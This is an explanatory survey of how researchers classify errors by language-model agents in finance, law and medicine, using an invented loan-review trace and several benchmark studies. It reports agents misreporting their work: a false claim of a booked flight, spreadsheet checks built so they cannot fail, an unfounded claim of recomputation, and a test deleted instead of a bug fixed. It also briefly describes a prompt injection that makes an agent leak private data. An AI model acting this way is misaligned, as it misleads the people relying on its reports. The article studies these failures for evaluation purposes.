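# Error taxonomies for language-model agents in specialised domains

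## How an agent's errors are classified

An error taxonomy is a fixed set of defined error types, with rules for assigning a failure to one or more of them. Researchers and engineers draw them up for language-model agents, which now do work in finance, law, medicine and IT operations, because knowing that an agent failed is not enough to decide what to change. Some error types, such as badly formed commands, occur in every field. Others matter most in specialised work, where an answer can read well and still be wrong by the standards of the profession. Expert reviewers of failed finance tasks singled out four of these: mistaking correlation for causation, misusing technical terms, skipping required steps, and making unsupported claims.

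### Agents and traces

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be a web search, a database query or a program that runs code. Ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results until the model stops or hits a limit. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, so a failure can come from either.

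A trace is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's stated reasoning, the tool calls, the tool results and the final answer. Many papers call it a "trajectory" instead. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* describes attaching scores or labels to a trace to work out why an agent succeeds or fails. The final answer is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat the stated reasoning as useful evidence but warn that it does not always match the process behind the model's output.

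### Why a success rate is not enough

Most benchmarks, the standard test sets for agents, report only the share of tasks passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass/fail mark leaves out the actions and reasoning that led to it. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both score zero.

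The researchers then read the traces of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, and found that 25 of its 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong. An agent passed a task only if it succeeded in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0% without any change to the agents.

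Agents with similar scores can also differ in how often they make a particular kind of error. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same on the strict measure, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break policy when a simulated customer kept pushing for an exception. A developer who saw only these scores would have had no reason to treat the models differently.

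### A loan review with four errors

In an invented example, a bank gives an agent a loan application from a packaging manufacturer, the firm's accounts, the bank's lending policy and access to the bank's loan records. Under the policy, the firm's cash available for debt must be at least 1.25 times its yearly loan payments, and the bank must establish who owns the firm before it approves anything. The agent's trace follows.

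1. The agent reads the application and the policy.
2. It queries the loan records and finds that 2% of borrowers with a relationship manager (a bank employee who looks after the client) defaulted, against 5% of the rest. It concludes that managers lower defaults and recommends assigning one to this firm.
3. It takes the firm's EBITDA of £1.2 million from the accounts, divides it by yearly payments of £0.9 million, and gets 1.33, which clears the minimum.
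4. It records the loan as approved.
5. It looks up the firm's owners in the company register.
6. It writes a memo citing a covenant, a condition in a loan contract, that caps the firm's debt at three times EBITDA. No document in the file contains this covenant.

Step 2 is a causal misidentification, an error in which the agent treats a correlation, a symptom or an earlier event as the cause of an outcome. The bank may well give managers to its larger and older clients, who would default less anyway. The agent did not compare similar borrowers with and without a manager, which it needed to do to establish that managers reduce defaults.

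Step 3 is terminology misuse, which means applying a technical term with the wrong definition, scope or formula. EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, and a firm cannot spend all of it on debt. If this firm pays £0.15 million in tax and £0.35 million to replace machinery, it has £0.70 million left, which is 0.78 times the yearly payments, so the loan fails the bank's test.

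Step 4 is a process error, which means omitting, reordering or misreading a step that a rule or procedure requires. The lookup at step 5 comes too late, even if the owners are respectable. Step 6 is hallucinated reasoning, which means a claim or inference unsupported by the sources, tool results or instructions.

These types can overlap. Nothing in the loan records supports the causal claim at step 2 either, so an annotator (a person or model that assigns the labels) could label it hallucinated reasoning. A codebook needs a rule for such cases. One option is to reserve "hallucinated" for claims with no basis in the file, and to use the causal label where the agent found a real correlation but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

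### Symptom, place and cause

An annotator can label an error by what visibly went wrong, where in the trace it went wrong, or why it went wrong, so each of the four errors has three different correct labels.

| Error | Visible symptom | Place in the trace | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers "lower" defaults | Unsound recommendation | Step 2, reading query results | No comparison of similar borrowers |
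| EBITDA as cash | Wrong ratio | Step 3, calculation | Wrong definition of the term |
| Late ownership check | Approval without clearance | Step 4, recording the decision | Policy condition lost from the plan |
| Missing covenant | Citation that leads nowhere | Step 6, writing the memo | No check of the memo against the file |

The last column is the least certain. The agent may have used a wrong definition of EBITDA, or the document tool may have returned the income statement without the cash-flow statement and the agent continued without it. The symptom and the place are the same in both cases, but the first requires adding a definition to the instructions and the second requires a better tool.

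Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, make the same point with a failed tool call. The agent may have invented an argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned a garbled reply that the agent failed to check. They therefore classify responsibility, mechanism, stage of work and the capability involved separately.

Place needs a rule of its own, because an early mistake can surface many steps later. Li and colleagues assign a failure to the stage where the evidence shows the defect entering, and fall back on its first visible sign when there is no such evidence. For *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators started from the failing test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision had led there, until they reached steps without error. *AgentRx* (2026) puts the weight on the point where recovery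 becomes impossible, which may come later. In the loan review the ratio goes wrong at step 3, but the agent could still have corrected it until it recorded the approval at step 4. (Step 2 came earlier but did not sink the loan review, so it is not the decisive error, the earliest mistake that made the run fail.)

The cause of an agent's error is harder to label than its symptom. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which software developers corrected or pushed back against a coding agent. A language model labelled the symptom and cause of each episode separately. On a sample of 100 episodes, two researchers working independently chose exactly the same symptom labels 79% of the time and exactly the same cause labels 65% of the time. Across all episodes, the model labelled the cause "cannot determine" in 27%. A chat log often contains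 the complaint about broken code but not the project files that would explain it.

Some schemes mix symptoms and causes in a single list. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, found this in studies that use language models to match patients to clinical trials, where "incorrect reasoning" and "lack of knowledge" appeared as independent types even though a lack of knowledge often leads to incorrect reasoning. When it does, both labels are correct and the annotator has no way to choose between them. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) avoids this problem by classifying 705 user-reported failures of open-source models separately by symptom (33 types) and by root cause (27 types).

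Even with a separate list of causes, an error may not have a single cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The software did not filter its inputs, the page contained the attack, and the agent may have failed to tell a planted command from a real request. Which of these counts as the cause depends largely on who is asking, since the developer can improve the filter and whoever deploys the agent can block the site.

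*ProbeAgent* (2026) also includes a correction in its explanation of an error. The explanation is written as $e = (b, \ell, \tau, \delta)$, where $b$ is the wrong or omitted action, $\ell$ is the point in the task where it occurs, $\tau$ is the condition that triggers it, and $\delta$ is the correction. Its example is an agent that computes a total and stops without saving the required report. Because the explanation includes the trigger, researchers can build a new task with the same condition and check whether the error recurs.

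### Choices in the design of a scheme

The loan review contains all four errors, so a scheme that allows one label per run would force the annotator to drop three of them. Single labels do give percentages that add up to 100%, whereas Tang and colleagues allowed several labels and their symptom shares added up to about 131%. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, a study of agents that hunt for software vulnerabilities, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each failed run a weight of one and divide it equally among the run's labels. The loan review would then add a quarter to each error type. This equal division is a convention, since nobody has shown that the four errors did equal damage. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) instead reports overlapping measures, including the share of runs in which the agent first attempts a consequential action before finishing the required investigation. The loan review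 would count towards that share because of step 4.

Errors can be labelled once per run or at each step. A single label for the whole run does not capture faults that did not change the result. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents that answered a trivia question correctly after wasting eight search cycles. During the run, one agent also confirmed that a man was an actor when its own reasoning had just identified him as a software engineer. A per-run scheme would record only a success. Labelling each step catches such faults but takes far more work, and some questions are not about steps. Lu and colleagues chose the unit to suit the question. They labelled what the agent was doing in each of 32,924 turns, but labelled what had blocked it once per failed run.

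Researchers can fix error categories in advance or draw them from the data. Fixed categories let them compare studies but may not fit the errors they find. When Li and colleagues mapped 1,196 failures from GitHub onto an earlier scheme of 14 types, designed for teams of agents, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in that scheme.

The alternative is open coding, which means reading cases first and naming what went wrong in each. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a paper on models that read text from images, describes the usual sequence. A language model made a first pass over 1,000 errors and produced 415 short labels. It then refined the labels by comparing them with new cases (constant comparison), while human annotators reviewed every change it proposed. Finally, a human expert grouped the labels into broader categories (axial coding). Coding usually stops when more cases yield no new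 types, as in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out research projects.

Other teams also use language models for the first pass. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a model described each failure, such as deleting a test instead of fixing the bug, in one sentence before the descriptions were clustered. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five models to label failures, partly to avoid the researchers' preconceptions. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* rejected automation for this work on the grounds that a model may force a new kind of failure into a familiar category. This is a serious concern in specialised fields, where the unfamiliar failures are the ones worth finding.

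Open coding also ties a taxonomy to the cases its makers read. In Li and colleagues' data, planning failures made up 8.1% of the cases from research papers and 0.7% of those from GitHub, while failures of outside tools and services made up 2.8% of the cases from papers and 26.3% of those from GitHub. These differences may partly reflect what researchers and GitHub users notice and report. Either way, a taxonomy built from only one source would have covered in less detail the failures that were more common in the other.

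### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two annotators apply the same definitions to the same traces and reach different labels, the definitions are not doing their job. Counting how often they agree is a poor test, because two people who labelled at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

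Suppose two annotators read 100 runs and answer one question about each: does it contain a process error?

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 40 + 45 of the 100 runs, so the observed agreement is $p_o = 0.85$. The first annotator answers yes 45% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance both would say yes on 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 of the runs and both no on 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275. The expected agreement is therefore $p_e = 0.50$, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

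Agreement between annotators is harder to interpret when an error is rare. Suppose two annotators review 100 runs. Both find the error in one run, neither finds it in 91, and each alone flags four of the other eight. They agree on 92% of runs, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Huang and colleagues report kappa because raw agreement makes a scheme with lopsided labels look more reliable than it is. Tang and colleagues report raw agreement because lopsided labels can lower kappa even when annotators mostly agree. Kappa seems the better choice for error taxonomies, because the annotators in the example flagged nine runs between them and agreed on only one, which is a bad result for anyone who wants to find that error.

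Published agreement between annotators depends heavily on how much work went into the definitions. Li and colleagues began with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote the codebook and its boundary rules, a second human annotator reached 0.65 to 0.71 on GitHub cases, depending on the question. The experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* needed five rounds to reach 0.85, and agreement still varied between error types. A contradiction between code and report was easier to agree on than a lapse of judgement. An average can hide this variation. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports a pooled value of 0.66, but six of its 18 categories fell below 0.5. In *BenchTrace* (2026), kappa between two AI annotators on the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, with low values where the list of types was more complex.

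Agreement between annotators also depends on how they work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 to 0.94, but a language model drafted the labels before two people reviewed them. Annotators who start from the same draft tend to agree more than those who label from scratch.

High agreement between annotators does not guarantee that the labels are correct, and it covers only the labels they compared. Lu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 on a pilot set, then used that set to write a script that labelled all their traces. A later check showed that the script had labelled much of the agents' work on specific vulnerabilities as general code reading. Correcting this changed 3,065 labels and raised the share of the agents' text processing classified as reasoning about vulnerabilities from 4.8% to 17.3%.

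## Expert review of failed tasks in finance and insurance

The four error types in the loan review come from *FinGAIA* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten finance agents on 407 tasks and sorted a sample of the wrong answers by type. A banker would recognise the mistakes, but the evidence behind the categories is thin, and later reviewers of finance agents have mostly sorted failures differently.

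### FinGAIA's tasks and scores

The tasks cover securities, funds, banking, insurance, futures, trusts and asset management. Four finance professors designed the scenarios and wrote the first questions. Six finance undergraduates, who had to pass a qualifying test, added the correct answers and noted the tools each task needed. Four professionals with more than ten years in the industry then reviewed every task, and a task entered the set only if all four approved it. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the work took about 90 minutes per task.

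ChatGPT's Deep Research mode scored highest, with 48.9% of its answers correct, and AutoGLM scored lowest, with 13.1%. Human experts scored 84.7%. In a smaller comparison on 50 questions, finance doctoral students scored 82.2%, ChatGPT 49.6%, and undergraduates with no training in finance 46.9%. All ten agents were mid-2025 products, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The published sample tasks are mostly lookups with one short answer. In a "portfolio allocation" task, the agent counts the animal species in a picture, uses that number as a rank to find a fund by its one-year loss, and gives the code of the fund's largest holding. In a "fraud detection" task, it listens to a news recording and identifies which of the listed companies mentioned had the biggest rise in share price that day. These tasks test whether an agent can chain several tools together without error.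 They rarely require it to work out why something happened, which matters because one of the error types is about causes.

### The five error types

Zeng and colleagues define five types, four of which match the errors in the loan review.

| Name in FinGAIA | What the agent does | Match in the loan review |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-causation misidentification | Wrongly treats a feature of a company or client as the cause of a business outcome, takes a superficial correlation for the real driver, or confuses the order of a business process | Causal misidentification |
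| Financial terminological bias | Confuses the regulatory definitions of similar terms, applies the wrong calculation, or ignores how context changes a term's meaning | Terminology misuse |
| Operational process awareness barrier | Misreads what a rule requires, leaves out a compliance step, or reverses the order of steps | Process error |
| Hallucinatory financial reasoning | Produces false facts, inferences or data without reliable evidence | Hallucinated reasoning |
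| Data type handling error | Cannot process the kind of file supplied, such as a video | None |

Two of these definitions overlap. If an agent gets the order of a business process wrong, the mistake fits the definitions of both a causal error and a process error, and Zeng and colleagues give no rule for choosing between them.

The paper describes the data type error as a limit of the software rather than a fault of logic. Excluding the affected tasks, whose files an agent could not open, raised Kimi's score from 28.6% to 37.7% and AutoGLM's from 13.1% to 21.8%, but barely changed ChatGPT's.

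Zeng and colleagues also describe the list inconsistently. In the text, they say there are six limitations but name only these five. In the abstract, they say there are five and name three, one of which, "cross-modal alignment deficiency", they never define.

### Four printed examples

Zeng and colleagues give one worked example for each type except the data type error. In their causal example, the agent has to identify a share from what an investor remembers about it. The share trades in Shanghai, the second and third digits of its code are the same and the fourth is 5, its name contains a province and a metal, and it closed at just over 25 yuan on a certain day. The answer is Shandong Gold. The agent found a code that fits the digits, 600535, and answered with its company, Tasly, whose name contains neither a province nor a metal. According to Zeng and colleagues, the agent treated the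 digits of the code as the cause of the company's name.

This example does not fit the paper's own definition. The puzzle involves no business outcome and does not require explaining why anything happened. The agent wrote down both clues about the name but accepted a company that satisfies neither, so it failed to check its answer against the conditions. A developer who trusted the label might try to improve the agent's causal reasoning, although rechecking the clues would have caught the mistake.

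The terminology example has a similar problem. The task is to calculate how strongly a fund's holdings lean towards size, value and momentum under Barra CNE5, a standard model of what drives Chinese share prices. The agent noted that its data library did not supply these figures, then made some up, such as 0.10 and 0.12, and reported the percentage changes between them. Zeng and colleagues' first complaint is that the agent wrote "market capitalization factor" instead of "Size factor". But the question uses the Chinese word for market capitalisation, and the agent put the English word "Size" beside it. They also mention the made-up figures, which explain the wrong answer much better and belong under hallucinatory reasoning.

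In the process example, a client uses borrowed money to buy 500 shares at 38.6 yuan each, or 19,300 yuan in all, and the agent must calculate how much of the client's available collateral this uses up. Under the rule, that is the amount borrowed multiplied by a set ratio. The agent took the ratio to be 80% but assumed that the client paid part of the price in cash, and got 8,577.78 yuan. The process label is defensible because the agent misread a rule, but "applies the wrong calculation", from the definition of terminological bias, describes the error equally well.

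The reviewers' analysis of this error also contradicts their own answer key. The key gives 13,510 yuan, which is 70% of the purchase, while the analysis gives 15,440 yuan, which is 80%. If the key is right, the agent also used the wrong ratio and the reviewers missed it.

Only the hallucination example fits its category easily. The agent was asked which violations China Construction Bank had disclosed in a notice of 15 March 2024, and it listed improper insurance sales, illegal fees and unqualified staff. According to the answer key, the notice concerned credit card instalments.

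### The sample and the missing agreement figure

Zeng and colleagues drew their categories from 50 wrong answers. If 10 of the 50 fall into one category, the 95% confidence interval for that category's true share runs from about 11% to 33%, so the sample cannot establish which of the five types is most common unless the differences are large. (Their wording is "50 of incorrect responses", which may have lost a percent sign. The ten agents gave roughly 2,900 wrong answers between them, and half of those would be plenty.)

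The comparison between agents is even weaker. Zeng and colleagues plot separate error profiles for six agents and report that Kimi made unusually many process errors, Reportify unusually many hallucinations and Cashcat unusually many causal errors. The fifty answers average about eight per agent. If four of an agent's eight answers have one type of error, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Zeng and colleagues describe these concentrations as statistically significant and say the details of the tests are in an appendix, but they are not there.

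A simpler explanation for Cashcat's profile may be that it could not read some of the files. It gave no error message when this happened, so Zeng and colleagues left it out of their comparison on readable files. A reviewer could easily attribute an answer written without the file to faulty reasoning.

The study also does not report how often two reviewers agreed on a label, or whether more than one reviewer looked at each answer. This is a serious gap because two of the four printed examples seem to belong under a different label. The definitions are still useful for describing what can go wrong in finance, but the study does not establish how often each error occurs.

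### First errors in research tasks

Later reviewers often labelled the first important mistake in a run, which avoids counting its consequences as separate errors. This is especially useful for *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose 200 questions each contain a chain of up to six steps, with each step after the first depending on the previous answer. An agent might have to find which of four companies had the highest profit margin and then look up when that company was listed. If it picks the wrong company, its final answer will be wrong even if all its later searches are flawless.

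The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, scored 67.3 out of 100, with partial credit for correct intermediate answers. Financial experts scored 81.7. The gap widened on six-step questions, where the model scored 31.1 and the experts scored 64.4.

Wu and colleagues sampled a fifth of the failed runs at each level of difficulty and labelled the first major error in each:

- Planning failures (38%): the agent tackled the steps in an order that could not work, or repeated a step that was leading nowhere.
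- Tool misuse (31%): it chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong inputs, for instance by searching share prices for the date a company went public.
- Hallucination (17%): it filled a gap with an invented answer and built on it.
- Extraction failures (14%): it picked the wrong fact out of a tool's results.

Only the hallucination category directly matches one of FinGAIA's four finance errors. Wu and colleagues do not identify the annotators or report how well they agreed, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

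Successful runs can contain errors too. In one run published by Wu and colleagues, a tool returned an operating cash flow of −137,607,237.29 yuan for one of five companies, but the agent's final answer gave −13,760,723.72, a tenth of the real figure. The run passed because the error did not change which company came first, but an analyst who copied the number into a report would have repeated the error.

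In *Mint-Agent*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two finance models and had doctoral researchers with backgrounds in both finance and AI read every trace and label its earliest consequential error. The traces came from two versions of FinanceAgentBench, a test in which agents answer analysts' questions about companies. The first version has 50 public tasks and the second has 27.

The smaller model, Mint-Cu, solved 68% of the tasks in the first version. The researchers labelled a further 18% "answer omission", meaning that the model left useful work out of its final response. On the harder second version it solved 42%. The most common error there, at 18.5%, was failing to extract the right evidence from the material it had found. Misunderstanding the task, misinterpreting financial information and omitting part of the answer each accounted for 7.9%, and fabrication was rare.

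These numbers depend on the test and the model. FinanceAgentBench passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so a single missing figure fails the whole task, which makes omission look common. In the second version, 18.5% is only five of 27 tasks. Wang and colleagues withheld the reward when training their models whenever the evidence did not support the answer. This may be why Mint-Cu seldom fabricated anything, and other models may fabricate more often.

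### Misreading and poor judgement in spreadsheets

The best evidence on how the mix of errors changes with ability comes from agents that build financial spreadsheets. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) present MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent must build a whole workbook from inputs and instructions. They estimate that the longest task would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. They tested 20 agents, including several running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

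The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, because a workbook had to meet professional standards, such as being easy to check and reuse, as well as have the right numbers. On the numbers alone, the best agent got 59% of the medium and harder tasks right. Poeltl and colleagues then looked for the main cause of the error in every workbook with a wrong final figure.

| Cause | Share of wrong workbooks | Example |
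|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Error in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

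Among the 12 agents running Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, while errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. Among the eight agents running Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the figures were 52% and 47%. These shares can mislead, because eliminating one kind of error raises the share of the others. Poeltl and colleagues report that the stronger agents had mostly stopped making the other kinds of error but made no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement.

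In several of these failures, agents misused terminology by applying a financial term with the wrong scope or formula. In one task, seven agents reported the balance of a company's share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the cash that had moved through that account, 26.4 million. Some agents used simple interest where the task required the Canadian method of compounding. Others compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. These examples show that agents built on recent models still misuse terminology. Poeltl and colleagues count the first two errors as misreadings and the third as poor judgement, so their totals do not measure how common terminology misuse is.

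### Invented products and unchecked results

Unsupported claims also persist, in different forms. The most blatant example comes from insurance. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) presents UNDERWRITE, a simulation of an insurance company's internal systems built with chartered underwriters, who also reviewed the company's rules and data and the individual tasks. An agent helps an underwriter, played by another language model, decide whether and how to insure a business. The simulated underwriter gives out at most two facts at a time, so the agent has to ask good questions. Thirteen models from 2025 answered between 30% and about 90% of the 300 tasks correctly.

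In 58% to 66% of tasks that called for insurance product recommendations, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products that the company did not offer, although they could have looked up the real ones in its guidelines. The invented products also led them to ask the underwriter for details irrelevant to the application. Models that invented products more often tended to give fewer correct answers.

Dsouza and colleagues wanted to measure hallucination in general with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. Most of the judges they tried caught the real cases but also flagged ordinary bad reasoning as hallucination, so they counted only invented products instead, which a judge can check against the guidelines. This suggests that the label "hallucinated reasoning" is too broad for annotators to apply reliably unless they have something definite to compare the claim with.

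They also counted tool errors, but the raw count would have misled a developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model, averaged 0.52 tool errors per task, while GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.21 and got only 30% of the tasks right. Sonnet often corrected failed calls, so its errors did little damage.

Many unsupported claims by agents from late 2026 are about the agents' own work. Poeltl and colleagues describe spreadsheets whose built-in checks could not fail. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. Dozens of workbooks from several agents had an overall error flag that could show "OK" even when some of the checks underneath it were broken.

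In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error a silent failure, because nothing crashes and the report looks as convincing as a correct one. Their test leaves the agent to work out most of what other tests fix in advance. A simulated investor has a trading strategy in mind but reveals its details only when asked. The agent must ask for these details, find its own data and run a backtest, which tests the strategy on past prices. It may not use anything dated after a set cutoff. Programs then recompute the reported results from the files the agent delivered.

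Cao and colleagues ran 150 sessions, 120 with four agents (one of them Claude Code with Opus 5.5) and 30 with a model that had no tools. No session passed. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but all 35 failed at least one programmatic check. In 29 of them, the agent had not supplied the trades or prices needed to reproduce its returns, and in 15 it had built a different strategy from the one the investor wanted. An LLM judge without the programmatic checks would have accepted 17 of the 35.

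One of these sessions contains two errors that a reader of the report would probably miss. The investor asked for a strategy that buys shares after a short-term fall. The agent, Kimi Code, ranked shares by how much they had recently risen, which is close to the opposite. It also reported that the portfolio's largest fall was 18.96% and claimed to have recomputed this figure from its own results. Those results give 21.91%, which exceeds the investor's 20% limit.

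Process errors occur here too. In 15 of the 35 satisfied sessions, the agent used data from after the cutoff or recorded trades as happening before the signal that was supposed to trigger them. The second mistake is like approving the loan before checking who owns the firm, and in a backtest it makes a strategy look better than it could have been. Late-2026 agents still make it, so stronger models have not eliminated process errors either.

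Cao and colleagues also checked whether their test had caused some of the failures. Two financial experts who had not helped to build it reviewed 60 of the failed sessions and attributed the first critical error to the agent in 53, the simulated investor in 3 and the grading in 4. The experts separately graded 30 sessions on four of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.93 between them and 0.87 between them and the LLM judge. These figures are far better evidence of reliability than FinGAIA provides, but they measure agreement on grades for fixed criteria, not on the choice between error types.

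Some of the missing files may reflect a lack of time, since each turn had a limit of 300 seconds and agents reached it in 70% of turns. Two strict completeness checks failed in nearly every session, and without them two sessions would have passed instead of none. An agent that could keep notes between attempts and received graded feedback after each one eventually passed all ten tasks, with a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

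### Causal errors in the later reviews

None of these later reviews reports causal errors as a separate type, but agents may still make them. Most of the tasks require a figure, a name, a decision under fixed rules or a working model, which an agent can supply without explaining why anything happened. Reviewers may well also classify causal errors as poor judgement or misinterpretation, as Poeltl and colleagues did with some misused terms.

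RFC-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used alongside their research tasks, is the closest these studies come to a causal test. A model sees a source article and an altered version of a paragraph, and must say whether the alteration changed a number, a direction, the tone or a cause. Their larger model, Mint-Ag, scored 98.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.3%. These scores cover all four kinds of change, so they do not show how well the models identified changed causes. Spotting a changed cause with the original article available is also much easier than catching the causal error in the loan review.

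## Expert error coding in law, medicine and science

The finance reviewers mostly sorted failures into about five broad types. Reviewers in law, medicine and science sort the same errors into narrower types, often separating mistakes that need different fixes.

### Twenty-seven legal errors

The most detailed scheme is for law. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) worked with licensed practitioners to define 27 subclasses of error in seven categories. Four categories form a layer for legal substance (errors about the law or the facts of the case), and the other three form a layer for the agent's own procedure.

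| Layer | Category | Subclasses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal substance | Authority | 4 | Citing Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles |
| Legal substance | Doctrine | 6 | Awarding damages where the remedy is restitution |
| Legal substance | Procedural law | 5 | Allowing 10 days for a civil appeal instead of 15 |
| Legal substance | Application to facts | 4 | Overlooking that the defendant is a state official, and so missing a bribery charge |
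| Agent's procedure | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Calling a contract valid and later voidable |
| Agent's procedure | Memory | 1 | Forgetting a fact that the user confirmed earlier |
| Agent's procedure | Tool calls and results | 2 | Reading a case date of 2018 as 2008 |

Zhou and colleagues call all 27 "hallucinations", even a wrong deadline or a misread date, so their hallucination rates can't be compared with those from finance. An annotator can also give one step a label from each layer, for example to record both that the agent cited the wrong article and that it misread a search result. This separates the symptom from its possible cause.

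Concept confusion, a doctrine error, means mistaking one legal concept for another. Under the doctrine of apparent agency, a person who acts for someone else without authority can still bind them if the other side reasonably believed the authority was real. A model that treats such a case as ordinary unauthorised agency applies the wrong rules from then on. If it picks the right doctrine but adds a requirement of fault, it has misstated an element of the rule. If it states the rule correctly but finds "good faith" in someone who, according to the file, knew there was no authority, it has matched the facts to the wrong element. A better definition in the instructions might fix the first two errors but would not fix the third.

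An omitted exception is a proviso or defence missing from the analysis. For example, a model may hold a party liable for breach of contract without considering force majeure, an event beyond the party's control that excuses the breach. The label applies only if the exception would decide the outcome.

Premature closure is a procedural error in which the agent settles on a criminal charge before it has read all the facts, then cites only the statutes that support that charge. To code this error, the annotator must also see from the trace that the agent never seriously considered an alternative. An answer that opens with its conclusion is not enough on its own.

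### Results on 3,414 cases

Zhou and colleagues assembled 3,414 cases, 1,872 with a fixed answer and 1,542 open-ended, from existing Chinese legal tests and recent national judicial examinations. They kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models, most of them small, all failed it on all four attempts, so the error rates apply to hard questions. For every case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a checklist of possible legal errors and legal experts corrected it. An LLM judge then read each full trace and marked which errors it contained.

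The table gives the share of runs with at least one error. ReAct is a simple framework in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. LawThinker is designed for legal work and adds a stage that checks what the model has found.

| Model | Legal error, ReAct | Error in agent's procedure, ReAct | Error in agent's procedure, LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
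| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 60.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 73.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.5% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% | 82.3% | 93.1% |

Changing the framework moved the rate of legal errors by about three points at most. Its effect on the agent's procedure was much larger and depended on the model: LawThinker helped GPT-5.4 and made the smallest Qwen model worse. A developer could not have seen this from a single hallucination rate. (Newer versions have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

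Even when the agents answered fixed-answer questions correctly, the judge found a legal error in 68% of runs, on average, and an error in the agent's procedure in 37%.

These rates are probably too high, because a run counts as faulty if the judge flags any item on a long checklist. If twelve items applied and the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would find an error in 46% of flawless runs. Three legal experts checked 1,395 of the judge's decisions and agreed with it on 86.9%, compared with 95.1% agreement among themselves. The published agreement rate with the judge does not separate false alarms from missed errors. The average share of applicable legal errors that the judge flagged is less sensitive to a single false alarm. It ranged from 26% to 36% across the 18 systems.

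Zhou and colleagues also measured which errors occur together, using a ratio called lift:

$$\text{Lift}(s,t) = \frac{P(s,t)}{P(s)\,P(t)}$$

Here $P(s,t)$ is the share of runs containing both errors, and a lift of 1 means that the errors occur together as often as they would by chance. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal had a lift of 2.82, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared cause. But the lift could also arise because both errors are possible only in cases that raise procedural law. If a third of the cases did so, two procedural errors that were independent within those cases would have a lift of 3 across the whole set.

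The scheme is also specific to Chinese law. It has no category for failing to distinguish binding from persuasive precedent, an error that would matter a great deal in a common-law court.

### Right conclusions from false premises

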